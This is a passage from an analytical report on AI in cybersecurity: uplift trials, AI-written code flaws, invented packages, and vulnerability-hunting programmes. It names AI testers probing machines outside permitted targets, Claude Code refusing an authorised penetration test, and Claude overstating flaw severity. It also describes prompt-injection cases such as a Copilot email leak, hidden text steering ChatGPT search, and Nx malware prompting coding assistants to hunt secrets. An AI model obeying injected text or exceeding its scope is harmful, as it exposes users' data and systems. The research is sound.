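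The findings soon went out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

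The models in the retest were newer, and Claude Code could run commands itself, while the earlier participants had to carry out a chatbot's advice. The retest can't separate the effects of these two changes, and it included no novices. Still, someone who can install Claude Code and type a request needs to learn little else for a task like this. The targets were unpatched and undefended, so the result applies best to neglected systems like the hospital server.

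### Forty testers with a widely available tool

A trial from November 2026 found a large uplift from AI. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people in China with experience in penetration testing and paired them by how much they had. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other could use no AI. Each had eight hours to find weaknesses in an identical practice network, part of which was reachable from outside.

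*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Yu and colleagues have all three, because they also ran the same AI tool once without a human.

| Result | People alone | People with AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
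| Found a weakness in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI found more in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be chance. The gap in reaching the internal network, 65% against 15%, is a less precise estimate. With 20 people per group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 20 to 70 percentage points.

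The AI alone beat the average person using it on findings and score, but did not get into the internal network. Its score would therefore have been a misleading measure of what people could do with it. People with AI intervened 1,131 times, most often to tell the model what to do next. Those interventions may explain why so many of them got further than the AI alone, though a single run without a human is weak evidence that the model couldn't have done so by itself.

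A participant without AI had the highest individual score, 158, while the best score with AI was 135. The participants without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, including ten rated high and one rated critical.

People with AI also made 505 attempts on machines or networks outside the permitted targets, compared with 8 in the other group. Four people made most of these attempts. This is a concern for companies that hire testers, because a careless scan can disrupt a system that nobody agreed to test. Criminals have no permitted targets, but an attacker whose tool probes unrelated machines is probably easier to notice.

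This is the best evidence so far that a widely available tool greatly helps people who already know something about hacking. But these results aren't directly comparable with RAND's, because the participants, tasks and kind of AI tool all differed.

### AI agents against professionals

Yu and colleagues built their network for the trial, but an earlier study led by Stanford University, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025), used a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in it. They compared the professionals' first ten hours with those of ARTEMIS, a harness they had built in which one model directs others, and also tested six existing AI agents.

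Participants earned more points for flaws that were more serious or harder to find and exploit. One version of ARTEMIS, which used a mixture of models, came second overall, with nine valid flaws and two wrong reports. A version that used only GPT-5 came seventh, and five of its 11 reports were wrong.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour to run, almost as much as a professional, who costs about $60. ARTEMIS attracted attention for a version that cost $18 an hour, which came seventh.

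The harness mattered a lot here too. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex, and none in a simpler research harness. Claude Code refused the task, but the same underlying model did it in ARTEMIS.

ARTEMIS could investigate several machines at once, which people can't. It broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers couldn't open its login page. But it struggled with anything that needed a mouse and a screen, and it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. It tended to report a flaw and move on, while the best professionals used the flaws they found to get further in. The unassisted AI in Yu and colleagues' trial had much the same weakness.

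Ten people are too few for a statistical test, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The university's IT staff also knew about the experiment and let through actions they would normally have blocked. No group of professionals worked with ARTEMIS, so the experiment compares an AI agent with people but doesn't measure uplift.

Hacking contests provide larger samples but less controlled comparisons. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box, had 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. About 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, against 46% of the others. However, the teams chose whether to use AI, and those that took the trouble to set up an agent may have been more serious to begin with.

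Accounts conflict on which teams benefited most from AI. Help Net Security reports that AI's advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and worse results for less skilled ones. Contest rank is a poor measure of skill because it partly reflects the help a team got from AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI teams were faster on Hack The Box, but that the top human team solved more challenges.

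### Analysts who check suspicious emails

Researchers have run fewer trials with defenders, but one is fairly large. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that sorts the emails employees report as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. The control group got the emails in random order with no AI. The second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged as malicious listed first. The third group got the emails in the same order as the second but didn't know that AI had arranged them.

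Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent caught 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure is partly a calculation, which assumes that analysts read only the emails the agent flags and that the agent makes no mistakes. The agent made none on the 93 emails in the study. About 12% of those emails were malicious, so a perfect agent would spare analysts the other 88%. If more of the emails are malicious and the agent misses a fifth of the malicious ones, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

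The agent had made no mistakes, so Bono introduced some by changing its verdicts. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Analysts were more sceptical when the agent called an email malicious. If the email was actually harmless, they were about as likely as the control group to judge it malicious.

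Bono concludes that analysts might as well skip the emails the agent clears. That saves time, but a malicious email that gets past the agent will then probably get through the whole review process. A company could reduce this risk by having analysts check a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of 58 people, also found that AI helped. Participants with AI raised fewer false alarms when judging phishing emails and missed fewer attacks when looking for intrusions. Neither study compared a frontier model with a weaker one, so they can't show whether defenders gain much by paying for the best model.

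### Programmers with coding assistants

AI assistants can help attackers indirectly if they lead programmers to write vulnerable code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues had people solve security-related programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

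Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller effect in an experiment with the programming language C. People with an AI assistant produced about 10% more security bugs than the control group, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

Today's assistants are far more capable and often write whole programs, so these results are weak evidence of how secure their code is. Tests of AI-written code without human participants can measure that more cheaply. Only trials with people can measure overconfidence, which might even have grown as the assistants improved, since people have less reason to check code that usually works.

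### A trial with three arms

None of these trials directly compares a strong tool that few people have with a weaker one that many have. A trial that did so would randomly assign people to use ordinary web search, search plus a common AI tool, or search plus a frontier model. The difference between the first two groups would show the uplift from the common tool, and the difference between the last two would show what the frontier model adds for someone who already has the common tool.

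The number of people needed depends on the success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, that the trial has to tell apart. The usual formula for each arm is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 50% one takes about 93 people per arm, or 279 across three arms. Lin and colleagues paid each professional $2,000, and at that rate participants' fees alone would come to $558,000.

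Even that sample may be too small. If the common tool raises success from 30% to 50% and the frontier model raises it only to 60%, the trial needs about 388 people per arm to detect the difference between 50% and 60%. Harder tasks might widen the gap between the models, but if the tasks are too hard, almost everyone fails, as in RAND's trial.

Both AI arms should use the same harness, or the trial will partly measure differences in the software around the models. The frontier arm should ideally run both with and without safeguards. The network also needs defenders who can respond to an attack, and AISI's ranges had none.

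Keeping AI out of the search arm would be difficult. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run such trials. One expected more cheating than in a drug trial, because a chatbot is easier to get than an experimental drug. The researchers suggested blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops, and letting participants admit to using AI afterwards without penalty. Trial staff would also have to turn off search engines' own AI answers.

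The search arm also has people work without AI, which few professionals still do. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 159 had used AI for it in the past year. The search arm is still useful for measuring the total effect of AI, but the common AI tool is a more realistic baseline for decisions about a new frontier model.

No published cybersecurity trial appears to have these three arms. Bono's trial had three arms, but two of them used the same agent. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used three groups and a web-search baseline to study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but it also compared people with and without a model, not a common model with a stronger one.

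The organisers of the trial will also have to work quickly. Claude Code could solve RAND's challenges by April 2026, a month before RAND published its trial results. If the organisers keep their tasks secret, they can at least test each new model on them without human participants, and recruit people again when the model's score changes a lot.

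## Coding assistants and AI search in everyday use

Most people who use AI on software are doing ordinary tasks, such as building a booking page or making sense of an error message, rather than attacking or defending systems. They still affect security because AI now writes much of the code that other people run. By early 2026 it produced about half of Google's new code, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives roughly the same share for organisations that have adopted AI coding tools.

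### How often AI-written code is flawed

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from 150 vulnerabilities in real projects. For each one, they removed the flawed code and asked a model to write it again, first as a single function, then as a whole file, then as a large part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked, then replayed an attack to check whether the old flaw was back.

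The six models wrote working code on 73.6 to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but they wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack on only 16.4 to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on this second measure. Someone who checks only that the program works would ship the vulnerability most of the time.

The gap between the best and worst models is small, at nine percentage points. It was much wider when Anthropic's models built exploits for Firefox. So far, a stronger model seems to help more with breaking software than with writing it safely.

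Wu and colleagues chose places where programmers had already made a serious mistake, so the original code would have scored zero. They also favoured the difficult cases. These results therefore don't mean that three quarters of AI-written code is vulnerable.

Other tests give very different rates. The best combination in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* scored 24% for security, close to the result for Fable 5. In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), models passed 56% of security tests on average. *Broken by Default* (2026) found flaws in 55.8% of the answers from seven older or cheaper models. But *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study of 7,703 AI-written files on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Only 12.1% of the Python files had a detectable flaw. Test designers deliberately ask for code that does risky things, such as opening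 a file uploaded by a stranger, which a lot of everyday code never has to do.

The results also depend on how the code is checked. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) relies on the company's own scanner, and scanners detect only the patterns they are built to find. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a scanner found the expected flaw in 18% of programs and people found it in 74%.

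The models in Wu and colleagues' test did best at memory safety, which means not reading or writing outside the memory set aside for some data. They succeeded in 34% of attempts. They almost never succeeded (0.7%) when the program had to prevent users from seeing information they shouldn't. A careful programmer checks the length of a message out of habit, but whether one customer may see another's invoice depends on a rule that the instructions never stated.

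### Whether newer models do better

Santos de Moura and colleagues studied 32 models from seven families, following each family over three releases. Each model wrote 100 answers to each of 119 small tasks, and the researchers tested every program against an attack. They were interested in code that works but is vulnerable to the attack, because people are likely to keep it.

In every model family, the newest release wrote working, secure code more often than the first. Google's models improved the most on that measure, but their rate of working code rose just as fast, so the share of their programs that worked but were insecure barely changed and was 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's share fell the most, from about 30% for GPT-4o to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight families also improved, and the researchers found no general security disadvantage to choosing one.

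Veracode is more pessimistic, though it sells code scanners and so has a commercial interest in poor results. The average pass rate in its tests has hardly changed in a year. This summer's leader, GPT-5.5, scored 68%, below the 72% that GPT-5 Mini scored in a test Veracode published in November 2025. Still, the two studies agree that OpenAI's big improvement came with GPT-5. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't extend it.

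Upgrading to a newer model can also bring back old security flaws. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, wrote less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, in most of the 16 categories of flaw that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined most closely. They recommend that developers rerun their security checks whenever they change models.

### More code, more flaws

The total number of flaws can rise even when the flaw rate falls, because people write more code when it takes less effort. A hypothetical company writes 100,000 lines a year with 0.5 flaws per 1,000 lines, or 50 flaws. With an assistant, its flaw rate falls by 20%, to 0.4, but it writes 300,000 lines and so adds 120 flaws a year, 2.4 times as many. To stay at 50 flaws at that volume, it would have to cut its original rate by two thirds.

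The rate may not even fall. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding assistants. They ran a scanner before and after each change to see which flaws had appeared or disappeared. The table gives flaws per 1,000 added lines, and the difference is calculated from their figures.

| Who wrote the code | Flaws introduced | Flaws fixed | Net increase |
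|---|---|---|---|
| People, with AI only advising | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| People and AI together | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| AI, more than 99% of it | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

When people and AI wrote code together, they left behind about as many flaws as people writing alone. Code written almost entirely by AI, often called vibe coding, added nearly five times as many on balance. Some of that difference may come from the kind of project, since people may leave a quick web app to the AI and write the delicate parts themselves. The developers in this study had also all volunteered to share their sessions. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the latest months.

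*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) had more reassuring results. It checked changes that AI agents and people had proposed to popular open-source projects for suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the code. It found such patterns in 2.9% of the AI changes and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code had a higher rate, 9.5%, but its typical change was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for a person, and longer changes have more room for mistakes. Per line, the differences between AI and people were negligible.

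Kraishan's data end in July 2025, before vibe coding became popular. He included only GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, whose maintainers probably don't accept code unread. Both studies may be right about the developers they observed.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

Few flaws get a public entry in a vulnerability database. Researchers at Georgia Tech's SSLab check those that do for signs that AI coding tools were involved, using a method described in *About Vibe Security Radar*. They start from the fix, trace it back to the change that introduced the flaw, and look for marks that coding tools leave, such as a co-author tag. AI models then check that the change caused the flaw.

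Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports 74 confirmed cases of vulnerabilities in AI-generated code by the end of March 2026, 39 of them rated high or critical. The number of cases rose from 18 in the second half of 2025 to 56 in the first quarter of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives the monthly figures for that quarter as 6, 15 and 35.

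That is a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of entries the team had scanned, but the method misses most cases. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had a fix to work back from for only 24% of the entries. Developers can also remove the marks of AI use. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, told The Register that OpenClaw, an AI assistant that seems to be heavily vibe-coded, had more than 300 security advisories, of which his team could link only about 20 to AI. He estimated that the true total is 5 to 10 times what the tracker finds.

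That would be 370 to 740 cases, or around 1% of the roughly 50,000 entries. AI writes far more than 1% of new code, but this gap doesn't show that its code is safer, because people are still finding flaws in very old code, such as the 17-year-old one in FreeBSD. Most flaws that assistants wrote this year have had little time to be found.

### Packages that don't exist

Programmers usually install some ready-made code, in the form of packages, from public registries such as PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. Coding assistants sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then publish malware under that name to infect people who follow the recommendation, a method known as slopsquatting.

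Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models writing code name packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Of the packages named, 5.2% didn't exist for commercial models, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The code contained 205,474 different invented names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6 and 5.0% of the packages they named were invented. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier. The better commercial models of 2024 already had similar rates, so two years of progress have brought the rest up to their level, but models still invent packages.

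All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a single malicious package could reach users of competing assistants. Yet attackers have been slow to exploit the invented names. About 1% were registered within six months, and names on an accidentally published list were no more likely to be registered than the others. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

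People do install packages whose names AI models invented. The security company Aikido describes how a researcher uploaded an empty package under the name "huggingface-cli", which models kept suggesting. It got more than 30,000 downloads in three months. By January 2026, another invented name, "react-codeshift", had spread to 237 code repositories through instructions that AI agents had copied, according to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks*. An Aikido researcher registered it before an attacker could. Both cases were harmless, and nobody seems to have counted the victims of malicious packages registered this way.

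An assistant could look up each package name before recommending it, but this doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on people's own computers already existed on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes.

### Assistants as targets

A coding assistant reads files and web pages, and it can often run commands with its user's permissions. It receives its user's instructions and this material as one stream of text, and it can't always tell them apart. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page in the hope that the assistant will follow them.

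In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data from its user's files without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

Assistants also have ordinary software flaws. Expel, a security company, tracks 50 published vulnerabilities associated with Claude and says the exposure is entirely in the tools around the model, such as Claude Code. Users can fix these flaws by updating the tools. Prompt injection is harder to fix because it exploits the assistant's ability to follow instructions, which is also what makes it useful.

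The best-known case of attackers misusing installed assistants is the compromise of Nx, a free tool that helps programmers build large projects and has millions of downloads a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, which stayed up for about five hours. On each machine that installed one, the malware looked for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If it found Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, it prompted the assistant to help with the search. It then posted what it found in a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, counted 2,349 different passwords and keys in 1,079 repositories.

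The attackers got in by other means, then used the assistants as a search tool they didn't have to write, which was already installed and which the owner trusted. Ordinary malware can also search a disk by itself, and safeguards blocked some of the attackers' requests. The attackers didn't need a frontier model, only a common one available on many machines.

### AI search

An AI search tool looks up web pages, reads them and writes an answer with links. For someone learning a known attack technique, it turns up little that an ordinary search engine wouldn't, but it can explain the material by putting the steps in order, defining a term or suggesting why a command failed. Meta's 2024 trial found that having an AI model gave people no significant advantage over using the open internet, but today's tools are much better, and no one appears to have repeated the comparison with AI search.

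The saving is probably larger when an attacker gathers facts about a target. Information about a company's staff, suppliers and software is often public but spread over dozens of pages. A search tool can gather it for each of the 1,000 people a fraudster wants to write to, which the fraudster couldn't do by hand. In the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, emails researched and written entirely by AI fooled as many people as those by human experts.

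State-backed hackers were early users of language models. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) mention that the Russian group Forest Blizzard used them to research satellite capabilities and the Chinese group Salmon Typhoon used them to gather information about victims. Guo and colleagues found real cases of AI use at this stage of an attack but no sign yet of large-scale use. But they judged that AI-assisted attacks on people, such as phishing and deepfake fraud, had already reached a large scale.

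Defenders can run the same searches on their own company and take down what shouldn't be public. More often, they use AI tools for smaller questions, such as whether a new vulnerability affects their version of a program or what an odd line in a log means. These answers are most useful where there is no specialist to ask, as at the hospital with the unpatched server. But a wrong answer can sound right, and if it leads the hospital to believe that its server isn't affected, the hospital may be worse off than if nobody had asked.

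Anyone who can get a page into an AI search tool's results can also influence its answer. In December 2024, The Guardian tested ChatGPT's search on a mock product page that included bad reviews. When the newspaper added hidden text with instructions to be favourable, ChatGPT's assessment was entirely positive. The same technique could put a fake support number or a malicious download into an answer. AI search users may see a single recommendation instead of the ten results they could compare on a search engine.

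Search features can also have flaws. Georgia Tech SSLab's tracker lists one in OpenClaw, since fixed, that let an attacker who controlled a link in the search results make the assistant contact machines on its user's private network. The tracker attributes the flawed code to Claude Code.

### Better code at little cost

The easiest way to get safer code from a coding assistant is to ask for it. Wu and colleagues reran four of their models with one extra sentence requesting secure code. The share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3, and by a similar amount for Qwen3.8-Max, but by only one percentage point for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The code worked about as often as before. The models were evidently capable of writing more secure code than they had been producing, and the makers of coding assistants could add such a sentence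 for all users.

A second model can also help, because models make different mistakes. Claude Fable 5 solved 113 of the 450 tasks securely, while 162 (36%) were solved securely by either it or GPT-5.6 Sol. Reaching 36% in practice would require always picking the right answer from the two, and AI reviewers aren't good at this yet. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of wrong work and rejected 8% of correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of wrong work but rejected 58% of correct work, so its verdicts barely distinguished between the two. Wrong work isn't always insecure, but a reviewer that misses most errors will probably miss many vulnerabilities too. Running an attack against the program, as Wu and colleagues did, is a much better check.

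Assistants also repair code. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, changes with AI-written code fixed 0.08 flaws per 1,000 lines, twice the rate of changes that people wrote alone. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found 675 security-related changes among more than 33,000 that AI agents proposed. Some of these introduced new weaknesses, so they need review like any other change. But small projects with no security staff now get suggested fixes that they would not otherwise have had.

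Safer code libraries protect everyone who uses them, whichever model they prefer. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, one task was to check the signature on a login token. The models' working code for this task was insecure 73% of the time in Go but only 4% of the time in Python. The standard Python package requires the programmer to name the type of signature to accept before it reads a token, so nearly every model named one. That requirement has improved the security of AI-written code more than several generations of models have.

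The same reasoning favours memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Go, which block most memory errors automatically. Older systems contain a lot of C code, which lacks this protection, and rewriting it by hand is slow and expensive. *AI Security Priorities* lists encouraging the use of these languages as a benefit of AI coding tools, and cheaper translation could eventually remove many old flaws like the one in FreeBSD. It would help less with new code, because assistants already avoid memory errors better than other kinds, and no language can determine which customers should be allowed to see which invoices. In Wu and colleagues' test, only 14% of the attempts in Go were both working and secure.

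### The net effect

Nobody knows whether ordinary AI tools have made everyday software safer or more dangerous, and the number of published vulnerabilities isn't enough to tell. Epoch AI counted about 2,500 severe vulnerabilities from notable organisations in July 2026, around five times the record before the Mythos announcement. But people had begun to search much harder, and finding an old flaw is a step towards fixing it. The long-term increase in published vulnerabilities had already sped up in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, according to Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*.

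Measuring whether coding assistants make software more secure overall would require tracking the number of exploitable flaws in software people use over several years, and how long each goes unfixed. Without that data, the best guess depends on who is using the tools. A professional team that reads its assistant's code, tests it and applies the suggested fixes may well produce more secure software. A beginner who publishes a shop's payment page without reading the code probably doesn't, and may never find out, since Perry and colleagues found in 2022 that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and trusted it more. There are many more such beginners than there were two years ago, and their customers can't tell whether anyone checked the code they rely on.

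## Searches for vulnerabilities in real software

Most of the software people rely on is older than today's coding assistants and still has undiscovered flaws. In spring 2026, AI developers began looking for these flaws on a larger scale than anyone had tried before, mostly with restricted models, and soon found them faster than anyone could fix them.

### Project Glasswing and Firefox

In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme offering up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false alarm rate lower than human testers'.

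Outsiders can't check the total because companies usually keep flaws in their own products secret until they have fixed them. Anthropic didn't say how many of the flaws its partners had fixed.

*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

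Many of the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos found may be minor. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 150 credited only three entries to Claude. This is weak evidence that the vulnerabilities are minor, because one entry can cover many bugs. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found all 271.

The search also missed some vulnerabilities. In November, OpenAI said its restricted model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. By then, GLM-5.3 had found the unpublished flaw it used in Epoch AI's attack.

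### Anthropic's reports to open-source projects

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. The table compares the totals for May with those for November. Some of the May totals come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November totals come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
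| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and the projects fixed about three. The share of reported flaws with a known fix rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

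Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and judged 94.2% of them real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The figure is also weak evidence about the 3,225 flaws, 63% of those reported, that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside review. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed reports. In November, Anthropic lowered several of its totals because many reports had turned out to duplicate its other findings.

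In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public list of individual flaws. He works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. The dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws around the end of August, but the list showed only 202. Claude also overstated severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

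Schneier complained in May that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic had already addressed some of this. Software companies customarily give a project 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing the flaw publicly, and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But the 90 days for the May reports ended in August. Even if all 421 fixes known by then had been for those 1,596 flaws, nearly three quarters of the flaws would still have had no known fix.

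### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May in response to Glasswing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. Its open-source arm, Patch the Planet, pairs OpenAI's models with engineers from the security company Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI, one of the project's systems looks for flaws that resemble old ones, removes duplicates and likely false alarms, and passes the strongest findings to engineers to confirm by hand.

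By late October, the team had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 projects, according to Trail of Bits. The projects had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%, and were still considering proposed fixes for another 213. The remaining 1,357 had no fix yet. Trail of Bits labels this group "reported + confirmed" but doesn't say how many the maintainers have confirmed.

The total also includes closed reports. Many of the listed bugs are in Scapy, a tool for analysing network traffic, and several have almost identical titles, so there may be fewer than 2,036 distinct bugs.

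The share fixed is still nearly twice Anthropic's. The team proposes a fix for many of the bugs it reports, which saves maintainers work. But the projects had also chosen to take part, so they were probably more ready to act on reports than projects that Anthropic contacts unexpectedly.

### Z.ai's 2,436 findings

Z.ai opened its own public list of vulnerabilities when it announced the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the total as 2,436 in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them high or critical in severity.

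Outsiders could check very few of these. noze's *GLM-5.3* found that on 18 August the list gave details of only 53, or about 2%, and kept the other 2,383 secret. It is normal to keep vulnerabilities secret until a fix exists, but this means the total is still mostly Z.ai's claim. No outside group appears to have published a review of the undisclosed vulnerabilities.

It also isn't clear how much of the total is due to GLM-5.3, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai credits its GLM models in general. Other organisations submitted most of the findings. The company Clouditera Security contributed 1,364, or 56%, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University contributed 325. If the findings are real, they show what experts can do with GLM models rather than what a model finds on its own.

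There is firmer evidence that publicly sold models find real flaws. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. That is over three times as many fixes as Anthropic's reports to open-source projects had led to by November. Anthropic says much of the difference arises because a company can tell its staff to fix its own code, while an open-source project often depends on volunteers.

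### The jump in published vulnerabilities

Epoch AI counted the high and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the spring figures to keep growing, because organisations often publish a flaw some time after finding it.

The timing suggests that Mythos caused the jump, but the number of flaws found depends on two things:

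flaws found = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar

The number of flaws found could rise to 3.6 times the baseline with no extra spending if a better model finds 3.6 times as many per dollar. It could also rise that much if organisations spend 3.6 times as much on an old model and the extra money is as productive as the first, or if both factors rise to 1.9 times their old levels. Epoch AI's data contain only the total, and both factors probably changed at once, because Glasswing brought a new model and a lot of free use in the same month.

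Published vulnerabilities were already increasing before Mythos, so some of the rise above the 2025 level would have happened anyway. The 21 organisations also had other models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, credited frontier models from both Anthropic and OpenAI with doing a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Comparing the 21 with organisations that had no access to Mythos would help show how much Mythos contributed, but only if the two groups were spending similar amounts.

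A cleaner test would give an older model and Mythos the same budget to search the same code, then have people check the reports without knowing which model produced them. The closest example is Firefox, where Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws and Mythos Preview later found 271. The later search should have been harder because Mozilla had already fixed the first 22. That counts in favour of Mythos, but Mozilla's announcement doesn't include the budget for either search, and a team is better at this kind of search the second time.

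The total number of published vulnerabilities is also rising. According to a Help Net Security headline, AI discovery is pushing the 2026 total towards 66,000. That total shows how many notices security teams have to sort through, but it is a poor measure of danger because it includes flaws in obscure programs as well as in browsers.

### One small flaw in curl

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data, with more than 20 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its developers had already checked it unusually thoroughly when Anthropic offered its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, access to Mythos. The access never arrived, so someone who had it scanned curl's 176,000 lines of code and sent him the results in May.

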